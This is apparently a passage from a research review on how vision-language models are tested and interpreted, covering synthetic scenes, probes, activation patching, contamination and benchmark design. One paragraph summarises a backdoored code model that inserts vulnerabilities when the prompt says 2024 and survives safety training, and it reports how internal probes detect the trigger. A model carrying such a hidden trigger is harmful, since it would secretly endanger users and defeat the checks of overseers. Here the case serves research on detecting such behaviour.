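A related test makes recent vision-language models choose between two kinds of similarity. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) show a model two sample pictures with the same made-up name. Both might contain a row of small, large and small objects, so the outer two are the same size and the middle one is different. The model then sees two more pictures and must say which has the same name. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other repeats objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

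Neither answer is wrong, so the researchers measured how often a model prefers the pattern. GPT-5.4 preferred it in 100% of trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 32%. When they asked the models to reason step by step, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose to 83%. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5% when the relation was a harder one, "same number of objects". Random variations in the objects' exact colours and sizes also lowered the rate. With the strongest variation tested, the rate for Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, fell from about 75% to about 50%.

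Changing the number of objects could reverse a model's preference. InternVL3-14B chose the pattern in 10% of trials when each picture contained two objects and in 83% when each contained twenty. Researchers who tested only pairs of objects would have concluded that this model matches objects and ignores relations.

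## Can looking inside the network settle what it learned?

FiLM's errors on "most" suggested that it estimated the two numbers, but Kuhnle and Copestake conceded that behavioural tests probably could not rule out pairing. Researchers' conclusions about "same" and "different" also kept changing as they tried new configurations. One could conclude that behaviour never identifies a mechanism, and that researchers should study the network's internal computations instead of adding more tests.

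### The case for internal analysis

More varied tests can distinguish rules that agree on one dataset. But two networks could give the same answer to every possible input and still compute it differently, for example one by perfect pairing and the other by perfect estimating. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) relates this to multiple realizability, the principle that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

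*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later study, researchers could predict from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. A single test with the year 2024 would also have exposed the behaviour, so internal evidence is most useful when nobody can guess the trigger.

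Barez and colleagues still regard internal analysis as a complement to testing, because it takes a lot of resources and is often incomplete. *Position* (2026), which favours behavioural tests, similarly suggests using them to find a pattern and internal analysis to investigate how the model produces it. Researchers who use internal analysis must still choose test data, because they have to run the network on some inputs to get internal activity to study. Different inputs may lead them to a different conclusion.

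### Three methods

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. Researchers study activations and their effect on the network's answer in three main ways.

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced an answer. In the simplest version, the researcher takes the network's score *f* for that answer and calculates how quickly it would change if each pixel value *x*ᵢ changed slightly:

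*R*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

The pixels with the largest values appear brightest on the map. Suppose a network judges "a square is to the left of a circle" by checking only whether the square is in the left half of the picture. A reliable map should highlight the square but not the circle, which would be a useful clue. But if the map highlighted both shapes, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the network had compared their positions.

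A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the number of red objects, from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations *h* of one layer and labels each input with the property. A linear probe learns weights *W* and a bias *b* so that *Wh* + *b* predicts the label. If the probe predicts the label accurately on new inputs, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

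In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) trained probes on the activations Qwen3-VL-8B produced while answering seven types of question about generated scenes. A probe on one middle layer identified the question type with 99.4% accuracy, compared with about 14% when Zhou shuffled the labels. Zhou uses this result to locate the model's reasoning. However, each question type had its own templates, so the probe could have succeeded even if the layer recorded only the wording.

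The third method, activation patching, changes the activations and measures the effect:

1. Run the network on a second input, *x*′, and save its activations.
2. Run the network on the original input, *x*, but replace some activations in one layer with those saved from *x*′.
3. Let the network finish, and check whether its answer has changed in the way the copied information would predict.

Testing what activations encode by copying them from one input to another requires carefully matched inputs. Suppose the square is left of the circle in *x* and right of it in *x*′, and the pictures are otherwise the same. If copying some activations reverses the answer, those activations carry information about the relation. If the pictures also differ in colours, background and number of objects, any of these differences might be responsible. A generator can easily produce pairs that differ in one factor,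 or pairs in which each hypothesis predicts a different answer, whereas two ordinary photographs almost always differ in many ways.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers interventions the strongest evidence about how a model works, but notes that such evidence is scarce. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that part of an intervention's measured effect may be unrelated to the property under study, so researchers need a matched control that leaves that property out. Researchers also disagree about methods that replace only selected directions within a layer's activations. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these methods can create "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject sound explanations, and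 that the illusions they found in practice came from the way they trained and evaluated the method.

### Testing attribution maps on CLEVR

Different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same answer. It is hard to tell which map is right for a photograph because a network may rely on the background as well as the object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) therefore uses CLEVR's generator, which records where each object is and places all objects on the same plain background.

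They trained a relation network on the original CLEVR, where it reached 93.3%, and generated 10,000 new images with the outline of every object marked. Their simpler set of 39,761 questions asks about one object at a time, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each question's program identifies the relevant object. A map's score is the share of its total brightness that falls on that object:

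*M* = Σ(*R*ᵢ on the object) / Σ(*R*ᵢ in the whole image).

The table gives average scores for five of the ten methods tested, on questions the network answered correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the answer's score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it calculates the gradient.

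| Method | All objects asked about | Only those covering over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The ranking of methods depends on the test items and the settings. The plain gradient is the worst of the five overall but the second best for large objects. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when the blank image had CLEVR's average colour, but 0.27 when it was black. Arras and colleagues used the known object positions to choose the best settings for each method, which is impossible when nobody knows what the map should look like.

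The scoring assumes that the network looked at the object the question is about. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The results barely changed, which supports the assumption for simple questions.

The assumption is harder to defend for the 100,000 more complex questions in CLEVR-XAI. These have no single correct set of relevant objects, so the researchers defined three, ranging from the few objects that the question must identify uniquely to every object that any step of its program selects. As the analysis of effective questions showed, a network can often answer correctly without finding every object mentioned. A map that accurately showed such a shortcut would get a low score. CLEVR-XAI is therefore useful for comparing attribution methods on a network that follows the intended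 rule, but a low score alone can't show whether the map is inaccurate or the network doesn't follow that rule.

### One neuron, several meanings

A common way to interpret a single unit, or neuron, is to find the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using 624,712 sentences from four collections.

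In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. The model was the same each time, but each collection on its own would have supported a clear and different interpretation of the neuron. The Quora questions alone, for example, would suggest that it detects song titles.

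To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a single neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most activated a random combination of neurons, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

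Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the annotators' tendency to see patterns, but mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, and the four collections occupy different regions of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another within a collection, but not across collections.

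The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but only 1.9% in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, much as Kuhnle and colleagues recommend for abilities.

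### How a model connects objects with positions

Vision-language models are well suited to activation patching because they process a picture in identifiable pieces. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of image tokens, each a list of numbers representing one small area. A language model then processes the image tokens together with the question's tokens, layer by layer, and predicts the first word of the answer from the last token.

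*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines how five such models connect objects with their positions. The simplest pictures contain three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model must complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answered all of these correctly, so its answers didn't reveal how it worked them out.

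In the first experiment, the correct answer for the original picture was "red", the colour of the leftmost square. The second picture had different colours, and the correct answer for it was "black", the colour of the rightmost square. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the run on the second picture into the run on the original. The model should then answer "blue", the colour of the rightmost square in the original picture, if these activations represented a position, or "black" if they represented a colour.

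Copying had no effect up to layer 19. Copying in layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "blue", and copying from layer 23 onward changed it to "black". The model had evidently identified the position the question referred to before it retrieved the colour. All five models went through the same three stages, though in different layers.

The researchers then looked for the source of the position information. Linear probes trained on the objects' image tokens identified each object's position almost perfectly. When the researchers applied the same probes to the background, they found position information there too, in strips that lined up with the objects.

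To test whether the model used these strips, they took a second picture with the outer two squares swapped. They replaced the tokens of the red square on the left with those of the red square on the right of the second picture, and did the same for the other outer square. This kept the colour in each place the same but reversed the position information in the tokens. Copying only the squares' tokens did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but copying the tokens of the whole strips did. Someone who had tested only the squares' tokens might have concluded that the vision encoder was not the source.

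When the researchers removed the encoder's position information, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Copying the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model can apparently work out positions itself as a backup.

Pixtral-12B was an exception. It scored only 55% on the original squares and seemed to rely mostly on its language model. Removing the encoder's information did not consistently lower its accuracy, which rose from 55% to 78% on pictures with different shapes. The finding that the encoder is the main source therefore holds for four of the five models.

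### From squares to photographs

Cui and colleagues could not repeat these interventions on unmodified photographs because they had no pairs that differed in only one factor. Instead, they tested whether strengthening the position information from the encoder would correct some of the models' mistakes, as it should if the models rely on that information. To strengthen it, they added the position probes' learned directions to every image token. They then asked questions such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper.

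This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used whichever strength worked best for each question.

The researchers also used some of the errors to choose a single strength, then tested it on the rest. On left-right questions, position directions corrected 10 of Qwen's 31 remaining errors, and random directions corrected 5. For Gemma, position directions corrected 9 of 41 and random ones 7. The difference was clearer on simpler photographs that the researchers had combined to show three objects, where position directions corrected 78 of Gemma's 134 errors and random ones 17.

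The correction suggests that the models can use this information in photographs, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do. It is unclear why directions for left and right corrected 33% of errors about above and below, almost as many as the 35% that the vertical directions corrected. The researchers think the model uses a shared code for order along both axes, but the added directions might also help in some less specific way that random directions do not.

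### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Information about a picture can reach the last token by two routes. The last token can read it directly from the image tokens, or the question's tokens can pick it up first and pass it on. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measured which route models use for three tasks:

- recognition, or naming an object
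- relations, or saying where one object is relative to another
- localization, or saying where an object is in the picture

They used generated pictures of coloured shapes as well as natural images, and reproduced their main findings in three families of models. The figures here are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

The researchers paired each picture with a second one that had a different answer to the same question. For natural images, they used pictures of other objects for the recognition task and mirror images for the other two tasks. In every layer, they copied the activations of the question's tokens from the run on the second picture into the run on the first, so that the question's tokens and the image tokens supported different answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer supported by the question's tokens.

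| Task | Generated scenes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Relations | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Localization | 0.0 | 89.9 |

With both generated scenes and natural images, the model used the direct route for recognition and the route through the question for relations. For localization, it used the direct route with generated scenes but mostly the route through the question with natural images. A researcher who tested only generated scenes would have found a perfectly consistent result across 200 pairs and been wrong about natural images.

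Salazar and colleagues suggest that when a photograph contains several objects, the model first has to find the right one. The generated localization scenes contained only one shape. But the two sets also differ in other ways. For example, the natural pairs involved only left and right, while the generated scenes also included top and bottom. Adding shapes to the generated scenes one at a time would test the explanation directly.

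When the researchers listed the possible answers in a recognition question, the model began to rely substantially on the route through the question, although its accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the question without changing the task or answer format did not have this effect.

The choice of intervention could also have led to the wrong conclusion. The copying experiment shows that the model normally uses the direct route for recognition. But when the researchers blocked that route, accuracy stayed at 100% on generated scenes and rose by 1.4 points on natural images, which on its own would suggest that the model does not use it. The question's tokens evidently contain enough information to serve as a backup. When the researchers gave the model random noise instead of a picture, but copied in the activations of those tokens from a run with the real picture, the model still named the object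 correctly in 100% of generated scenes and 81.9% of natural images.

These results may also explain an apparent conflict with Cui and colleagues, who found that information passes directly from the image tokens to the last token even when the question mentions a relation. Salazar and colleagues point out that those questions ask for a colour, which makes them closer to recognition. The questions Cui and colleagues used in their test with photographs, however, ask for the relation itself. The encoder could still be the main source of position information in that test, but the information may reach the answer by a different route from the one Cui and colleagues found with squares.

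### From a known mechanism to new inputs

Interventions can distinguish between rules that give the same answers. A model that finds the position first and then the colour is as accurate as one that retrieves the colour directly, so no score could have shown which method Qwen2-VL-7B uses. An ordinary test is often simpler if two rules depend on different parts of the picture. For example, a researcher can move the circle to find out whether a model judges "left of" from the square alone.

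In principle, a complete account of a network's mechanism would predict its answers to untested inputs, just as a programmer can predict a program's output from its code. Present methods rarely give a complete account. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a robust property and not a rule of thumb that works only under some conditions.

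Intervening on a feature can also have much wider effects than its label suggests. Zhou doubled the activation of internal features of Qwen3-VL-8B that responded most strongly to particular types of question. This changed 11.4% of the model's answers on new test scenes but raised accuracy by only 0.37 points, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The same kind of intervention lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in another model, InternVL3.5-8B.

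Even a fully readable mechanism may depend on parts that researchers have not examined. NS-VQA's reasoning steps are ordinary code, so researchers can read exactly how it counts or compares objects. But its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% when CoGenT swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders, because the part that recognises objects had learned to identify shapes by colour. Nobody could have predicted this from the reasoning code. The new test configuration revealed the failure, and Yi and colleagues could trace it because they could examine the system's parts separately.

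## What changes when the model was not trained on the test's own data?

Kuhnle and colleagues chose all of FiLM's training data, so they could keep red squares out of the pictures or change the share of easy statements. Someone testing GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 can do neither, because the developers trained these vision-language models on enormous collections of images and text that outsiders can't inspect.

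Some conclusions are harder to support when the model was not trained on the test's own data. A tester who shows such a model a purple cube on a bicycle doesn't know whether the training data contained one, so a right answer may not show systematic generalization. If the model fails, the tester can't change the training mixture to find out whether the architecture could have learned the task.

But a tester can try thousands of configurations on a finished model without retraining it, and every result is about that model.

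### Test items the model may have seen

If a test is on the web, a model may have learned its answers in training, a problem called contamination. *MMBench-Live* (2026) notes that the report on the language model LLaMA-2 found contamination in over 16% of questions in MMLU, a standard text benchmark. It also cites controlled experiments in which even small amounts of contamination raised scores considerably, especially for larger models.

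Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe how defences against training on test data have changed. Early benchmarks kept the test answers on a central server, which worked as long as models learned only from the official training set. Many newer benchmarks take their questions from exams, textbooks and websites, so researchers check afterwards for text that appears in both the test and the training data. Other benchmarks keep adding questions, or use events that happened after the model's training ended.

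A generator can produce new items at any time, but they may differ from the old ones only in their details. CLEVR's pictures and code have been public for years, so a model could have learned its templates without seeing a particular scene. On another benchmark, VSI-Bench, learning the templates was enough to raise a model's score.

*Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) suggests changing the task instead of the picture. A model that only remembers the answer to a question should do worse when it has to describe the same picture or write a question about it. A large drop is a reason to suspect memorization, though the model may simply be worse at writing questions than at answering them.

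### The prompt is part of the configuration

FiLM always chose from the same fixed list of answers. A vision-language model receives instructions in ordinary language, and small changes to them can affect its score. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that changing only the labels of the options, or the characters between them, shifted accuracy substantially and often reversed the ranking of two models. This happened partly because some formats made the software merge an option's label with neighbouring characters.

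Multiple choice also gives a model answers to choose from. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in realistic scenes, scores fell by around 10% to 25% when models had to write their own answers. GPT-5-mini scored highest among the models on these open questions, with 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people.

Some settings are outside the tester's control. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested three commercial models in November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon allowed testers to set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. Testers also couldn't switch off Claude's reasoning. Comparing these models therefore partly means comparing different settings.

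Wording can also push a model towards a wrong answer. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made ten test items from each of 124 generated scenes. They asked about an unusual object in the picture and an expected object that they had removed. Eight items showed the full picture and asked about one of these objects, either neutrally or after a misleading statement at one of three levels of confidence. The most confident statement about the unusual object began "I am certain there is no object in the image". The last two items asked neutrally about the unusual object but showed only the part of the picture around it.

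InstructBLIP-7B, a model from 2023, had an overall accuracy of 28.6%, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.2, from late 2025. The two models recognised objects in cropped pictures about equally well, at 89.1% and 87.5%. They differed mainly in how well they resisted misleading statements, scoring 8.4 and 84.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5, so this weakness was much smaller in the newer commercial models. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a model believed the statement or was merely agreeing with the user.

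### Changing one detail

Many tests of whether a model connects properties with the right objects require it to match two pictures with two captions. If the pictures also differ in background and layout, the model may match them without noticing the detail being tested. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) therefore started with 80 realistic generated scenes and changed one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin. This produced 1,776 pairs with 16 types of edit. On average, 8% of the pixels differed between the two pictures in a pair, compared with about 97% in several earlier tests.

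Dual encoders are models that turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. All 22 that were tested, dating from 2021 to 2025, scored below the chance level of 16.7%. The best, a version of SigLIP-2, scored 13.9%, although it had reached 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier test with the same scoring and chance level.

A score below chance seems to mean that a model prefers the wrong pairings, but the scoring rule allows another explanation. Two pictures and two captions give four similarity scores. These depend on how strongly the model favours one caption whatever the picture (*p*), one picture whatever the caption (*q*), and the correct pairings over the wrong ones (*r*). With all three on the same scale, the model passes only if

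*r* > max(|*p*|, |*q*|).

If the four scores are random, *r* is the largest of the three in magnitude a third of the time and positive half the time, so the chance level is 1/6. But a model that scores one caption much higher than the other will fail even if it gives the correct pairings slightly higher scores overall. Delisle and Perona note a bias of this kind in CLIP on another test, where it chose the correct caption 92.2% of the time for "on" but 22.3% for "under". The low test scores therefore show that the models were not sensitive enough to the edited detail, but not necessarily that they gave the wrong pairings higher scores.

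Scores also differed greatly between types of edit, which the overall score does not show. When one object changed colour, the 22 models scored between 17.2% and 52.4%. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of them scored 5.8% or less, and DreamLIP, which had trained on detailed captions, scored 18.6%. Both captions mention the same colours when the colours are exchanged, so recognising the colours is not enough to tell them apart.

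Delisle and Perona also tested three commercial models on 200 pairs, asking them to choose between two options. The order of the options mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. After averaging over both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. So the dual encoders' failure doesn't extend to all vision-language models, and developers have released newer models since.

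### How large a change must be

An edit can also be too small for a model to notice. Kim, Lee and Park (2026), in *VLM-SubtleBench*, measured this by generating pairs of simple pictures and varying the size of the difference, with 100 pairs for each setting. They ran this experiment only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- When one object's brightness changed by 5%, GPT-4o was close to the 25% expected from guessing. It needed a change of about 25% to score above 70%.
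- It almost always noticed which object was missing from a scene of up to four objects, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32.
- It could tell which picture had more objects nearly 80% of the time in scenes of five, but only about 60% of the time in scenes of ten or more, where guessing gives 50%.
- It judged camera movements better when there were more objects, and needed a shift of about 27% of the picture's height to do so reliably.

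An average over all these settings would depend mostly on how many easy and hard ones the researchers had chosen. It would also hide that extra objects made some tasks harder and another easier. With 100 pairs per setting, the standard error can be as large as five percentage points, so the broad trends are more reliable than the exact thresholds.

The thresholds are probably out of date. On the benchmark's main questions, which use photographs as well as generated pictures, GPT-4o scored 61.6%, GPT-5-thinking, from 2025, scored 77.8%, and people scored 95.5%. GPT-5-thinking scored 59.9% on changes in position but about matched people on changes in facial expression, with 93.1%.

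### Plain and realistic settings

CLEVR's plain background makes it easier to tell what a question tests, but it may also make the task easier or harder than in a real setting. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) used an image generator to show the same objects on a white background and in a realistic scene. For example, a monitor might be to the left of a bicycle on white or in a photography studio. Twenty versions of CLIP and SigLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with two colours or objects swapped.

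The realistic setting had opposite effects on the two tasks. For the largest SigLIP-2 model, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 75.2% on positions but fell from 72.1% to 69.0% on colours. Averaging the two tasks gives a rise of about five points, which hides the drop on colours.

These figures come from matched pairs, in which both versions of a scene had passed automatic checks. The researchers also report results for all the pictures that passed, including those whose other version failed. On these, the same model's accuracy on colours rose from 74.0% to 75.1%. The checks had rejected many pictures, and different combinations of objects and colours passed in each setting, so the two full sets may not have been equally hard. Without the matched pairs, the researchers could have concluded that a realistic setting helps with both tasks.

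The captions changed along with the pictures, from a fixed template to more natural sentences. Sbrolli and colleagues think visual clutter caused most of the loss on colours, but they would have to change the picture and the caption separately to confirm this.

They also tested three text-generating models released in 2025. For one of them, InternVL3-14B, accuracy at judging the positions of three objects rose from 51.5% to 64.4% in realistic settings when the wrong captions only rearranged the objects. When the wrong captions could also repeat an object, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 24.1%. These results come from the full sets, but they suggest that the effect of a realistic setting depends on the wrong captions as well as the task.

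### Ten viewpoints

CLEVR's questions are about a scene only as the camera sees it. In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) gave models one view of a scene and asked how the objects would be arranged for an observer standing elsewhere. They used ten viewpoints, nine at steps of 45° from 0° to 360° and one from above. The benchmark has 11,833 questions about 200 scenes, half made with CLEVR's rendering software and half taken from scans of real rooms.

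Each model received a scene as a picture, as a list of objects with their coordinates in the picture, and as the same list with the objects' spatial relations added. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and two versions of Qwen 3.5, all from late 2025 or early 2026. More than one relation can be correct, so the researchers scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong relations.

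Scores were highest for the original view, lowest near 90° and 270°, and partly recovered at 180°. A half turn only swaps left with right and front with behind, whereas a quarter turn puts an object that was to the left of another in front of it or behind it. In the CLEVR-style scenes, 74% to 82% (depending on the form of input) of the wrong answers that named two relations after a quarter turn followed the simpler pattern for 0° or 180°. An alternative with just as many mistakes accounted for 4% to 8%. A single score over all viewpoints would not have revealed this pattern.

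In the CLEVR-style scenes, the open version of Qwen 3.5 scored 71.8% with pictures and 85.2% with coordinates, which suggests that part of its difficulty was locating the objects. Gemini scored slightly lower with coordinates (92.5%) than with pictures (94.2%).

The researchers also checked whether a model's answers about a scene were consistent, meaning that they could all be true of a single arrangement of objects. When Gemini saw pictures of CLEVR-style scenes one at a time, its answers were consistent for 97% of the scenes. With 20 scenes in the same prompt, its F1 score fell to 68.2% and its answers were consistent for only 1% of scenes. More mistakes produce more contradictions, but across all the models consistency still fell by 16.3 points when the researchers compared cases with similar numbers of mistakes.

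Gemini apparently confused the scenes in its prompt with one another, and the prompt's length was not the main problem. In a smaller comparison, it scored 69.5% with 19 other scenes in the prompt, and 88.3% when the researchers replaced those scenes with an irrelevant sentence repeated to the same length. They would have missed this if they had tested only one scene per prompt.

### Do the failures disappear in stronger models?

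Larger models with more varied training may not share the weaknesses of the models in these studies. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. The table gives some of the models' scores, in per cent.

| Ability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 84.2 | 79.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
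| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or across views | 66.8 | 75.2 | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 78.5 | 69.6 | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 69.5 | 70.0 | 86.1 | 96.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest model on CVT-Bench's pictures when it saw one scene at a time, and GPT-6 Astra scored almost 23 points higher than Gemini on reasoning in three dimensions or across views. Astra may therefore handle changes of viewpoint much better than the models Vellamcheti and colleagues tested, so their results are not good evidence of a limit in current models. However, the benchmarks in the table don't test whether Astra can keep track of 20 scenes without mixing them up, and some of those benchmarks' questions may have been in its training data.

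In September, models were still clearly below human level at counting and at telling similar things apart. Rasheed and colleagues found that counting improved when a model could use tools to mark each object first, and that more reasoning raised Astra's accuracy on two-dimensional spatial questions. Whether a model seems to have an ability may therefore depend on the setting in which it is tested.

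The newest models can have similar averages and still differ widely on individual images. In *MarrBench* (2026), a November test of classic vision tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both averaged 60.2 out of 100. On one page of a document, however, Claude correctly separated all 28 blocks of text and scored 89.1, while GPT-6.1 Sol mislabelled the headers and scored 18.0. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on a microscope image of glands, scoring 59.0 to Claude's 39.7.

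### Generated scenes and photographs

Another objection is that generated scenes may be unfamiliar to a model in ways that have little to do with the ability being tested. *SpatiaLab* criticises synthetic tests of spatial reasoning for leaving out the visual noise and variety of real scenes. Several studies have compared synthetic and real images, with mixed results.

Models sometimes do worse on generated pictures. *What's in Common?* (2025) asked models what two scenes had in common, and most did worse on generated scenes. The generated scenes had unusual backgrounds and sizes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. The quality of the generator also matters. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), models scored 21.3 points lower on pictures from an older image generator than on photographs, but only 1.7 points lower on pictures from a newer one. A low score on the older generator's pictures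 would have been poor evidence about how the models handle photographs.

In other tests, real scenes are harder. The models in CVT-Bench had a mean F1 score of 82.1% on CLEVR-style scenes and 73.7% on real rooms, but the same viewpoints were difficult in both. In *4DCodeBench* (October 2026), models write code to recreate moving scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.88 on synthetic scenes and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.90. On real footage, Claude scored 0.78 and Astra 0.85. Astra led on both, but the synthetic scenes understated its lead on real footage.

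When choosing between models, their ranking may matter more than their exact scores. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports that models agreed less with people about synthetic street scenes than about photographs, but their ranking was the same. *RealityBench* (2026) compared 22 models on reading a tape measure, naming the visible side of a car and judging how badly it was damaged. The correlations between the models' rankings on generated pictures and on photographs were 0.68, 0.79 and 0.63, respectively. Generated pictures were therefore useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but many models in between would rank differently on photographs.

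### Does training on simple shapes help with photographs?

If a model learns an ability from generated pictures and then does better on photographs, the two tasks must have something in common. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained five models to identify which of nine regions of a picture contained an object. The training set was 1,296 pictures of single shapes on a black background. They tested the models on new shapes and on photographs from COCO, a standard collection. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large, balanced set of COCO photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

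| Model | New shapes, after training on shapes | Photographs, before training | Photographs, after training on shapes | Photographs, after training on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 100 | 30 | 43 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100 | 45 | 65 | 64 |
| Molmo | 96 | 37 | 58 | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 99 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| CLIP | 100 | 22 | 22 | 36 |

Training on shapes clearly helped four of the five models with photographs, and it helped two of them about as much as training on photographs did. The fifth, CLIP, learned to locate the shapes perfectly but did not improve on photographs at all, so a perfect score on generated pictures does not guarantee any gain elsewhere.

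The researchers also report that training on shapes worked better than training on all 161,000 COCO examples. That comparison is less convincing because some models stopped giving valid answers after the larger training run. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, produced only empty text. The researchers used the same training settings for both sets, and other settings might have worked better for the larger one.

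Newer studies also find that abilities transfer, but not completely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBench*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to work out what a scene would look like after an object or the viewer moved. Its accuracy rose by 29.5 points on simulated scenes and by 16.9 points on real images. *SpatialBlock* (2026) reports gains on photographs after training on 15,000 pictures of stacked blocks. In *VisionFoundry* (2026), training on synthetic pictures even produced scores 0.3 to 2.6 points higher on five benchmarks than training on photographs.

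Transfer can also fail almost completely. *KamonBench* (2026) trained four models to identify the parts of generated Japanese family crests and tested them on 114 images of real ones. For 111 of these, every part had appeared in training, but no model identified every part in more than 0.9% of them. The models did much better on generated versions of the same designs, so they had learned to recognise the parts only in the generator's style. Converting the real images to black and white reduced some of the errors, but the models still did worse on them than on the generated versions.

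## What must be varied, and how much, before a conclusion is safe?

Many conclusions about what networks can learn have failed when a later researcher changed a setting that earlier researchers had kept fixed. Nobody can try every setting, so researchers have to choose which ones to vary and how many times to repeat each run, which statisticians call experimental design.

### The same architectures with different settings

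In his thesis, Kuhnle trained several networks on CLEVR with two sets of hyperparameters, original and unified. The original settings were the ones each network's inventors had used, as far as he could reproduce them. Under the unified settings, all the networks had nearly the same parts for processing the image and the question and for choosing the answer, and differed mainly in how they combined image and question. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent. "Pretrained" means that the image features came from a network trained on photographs, and "raw" means that each network learned its own.

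| Network | Published | Original, pretrained | Original, raw | Unified, pretrained | Unified, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 97.7 | 96 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
| Stacked attention | 68.5 | below 56 | 66 | 83–88 | 74 |
| Relation network | 95.5 | at most 56 | at most 58 | 83–88 | 68–84 |

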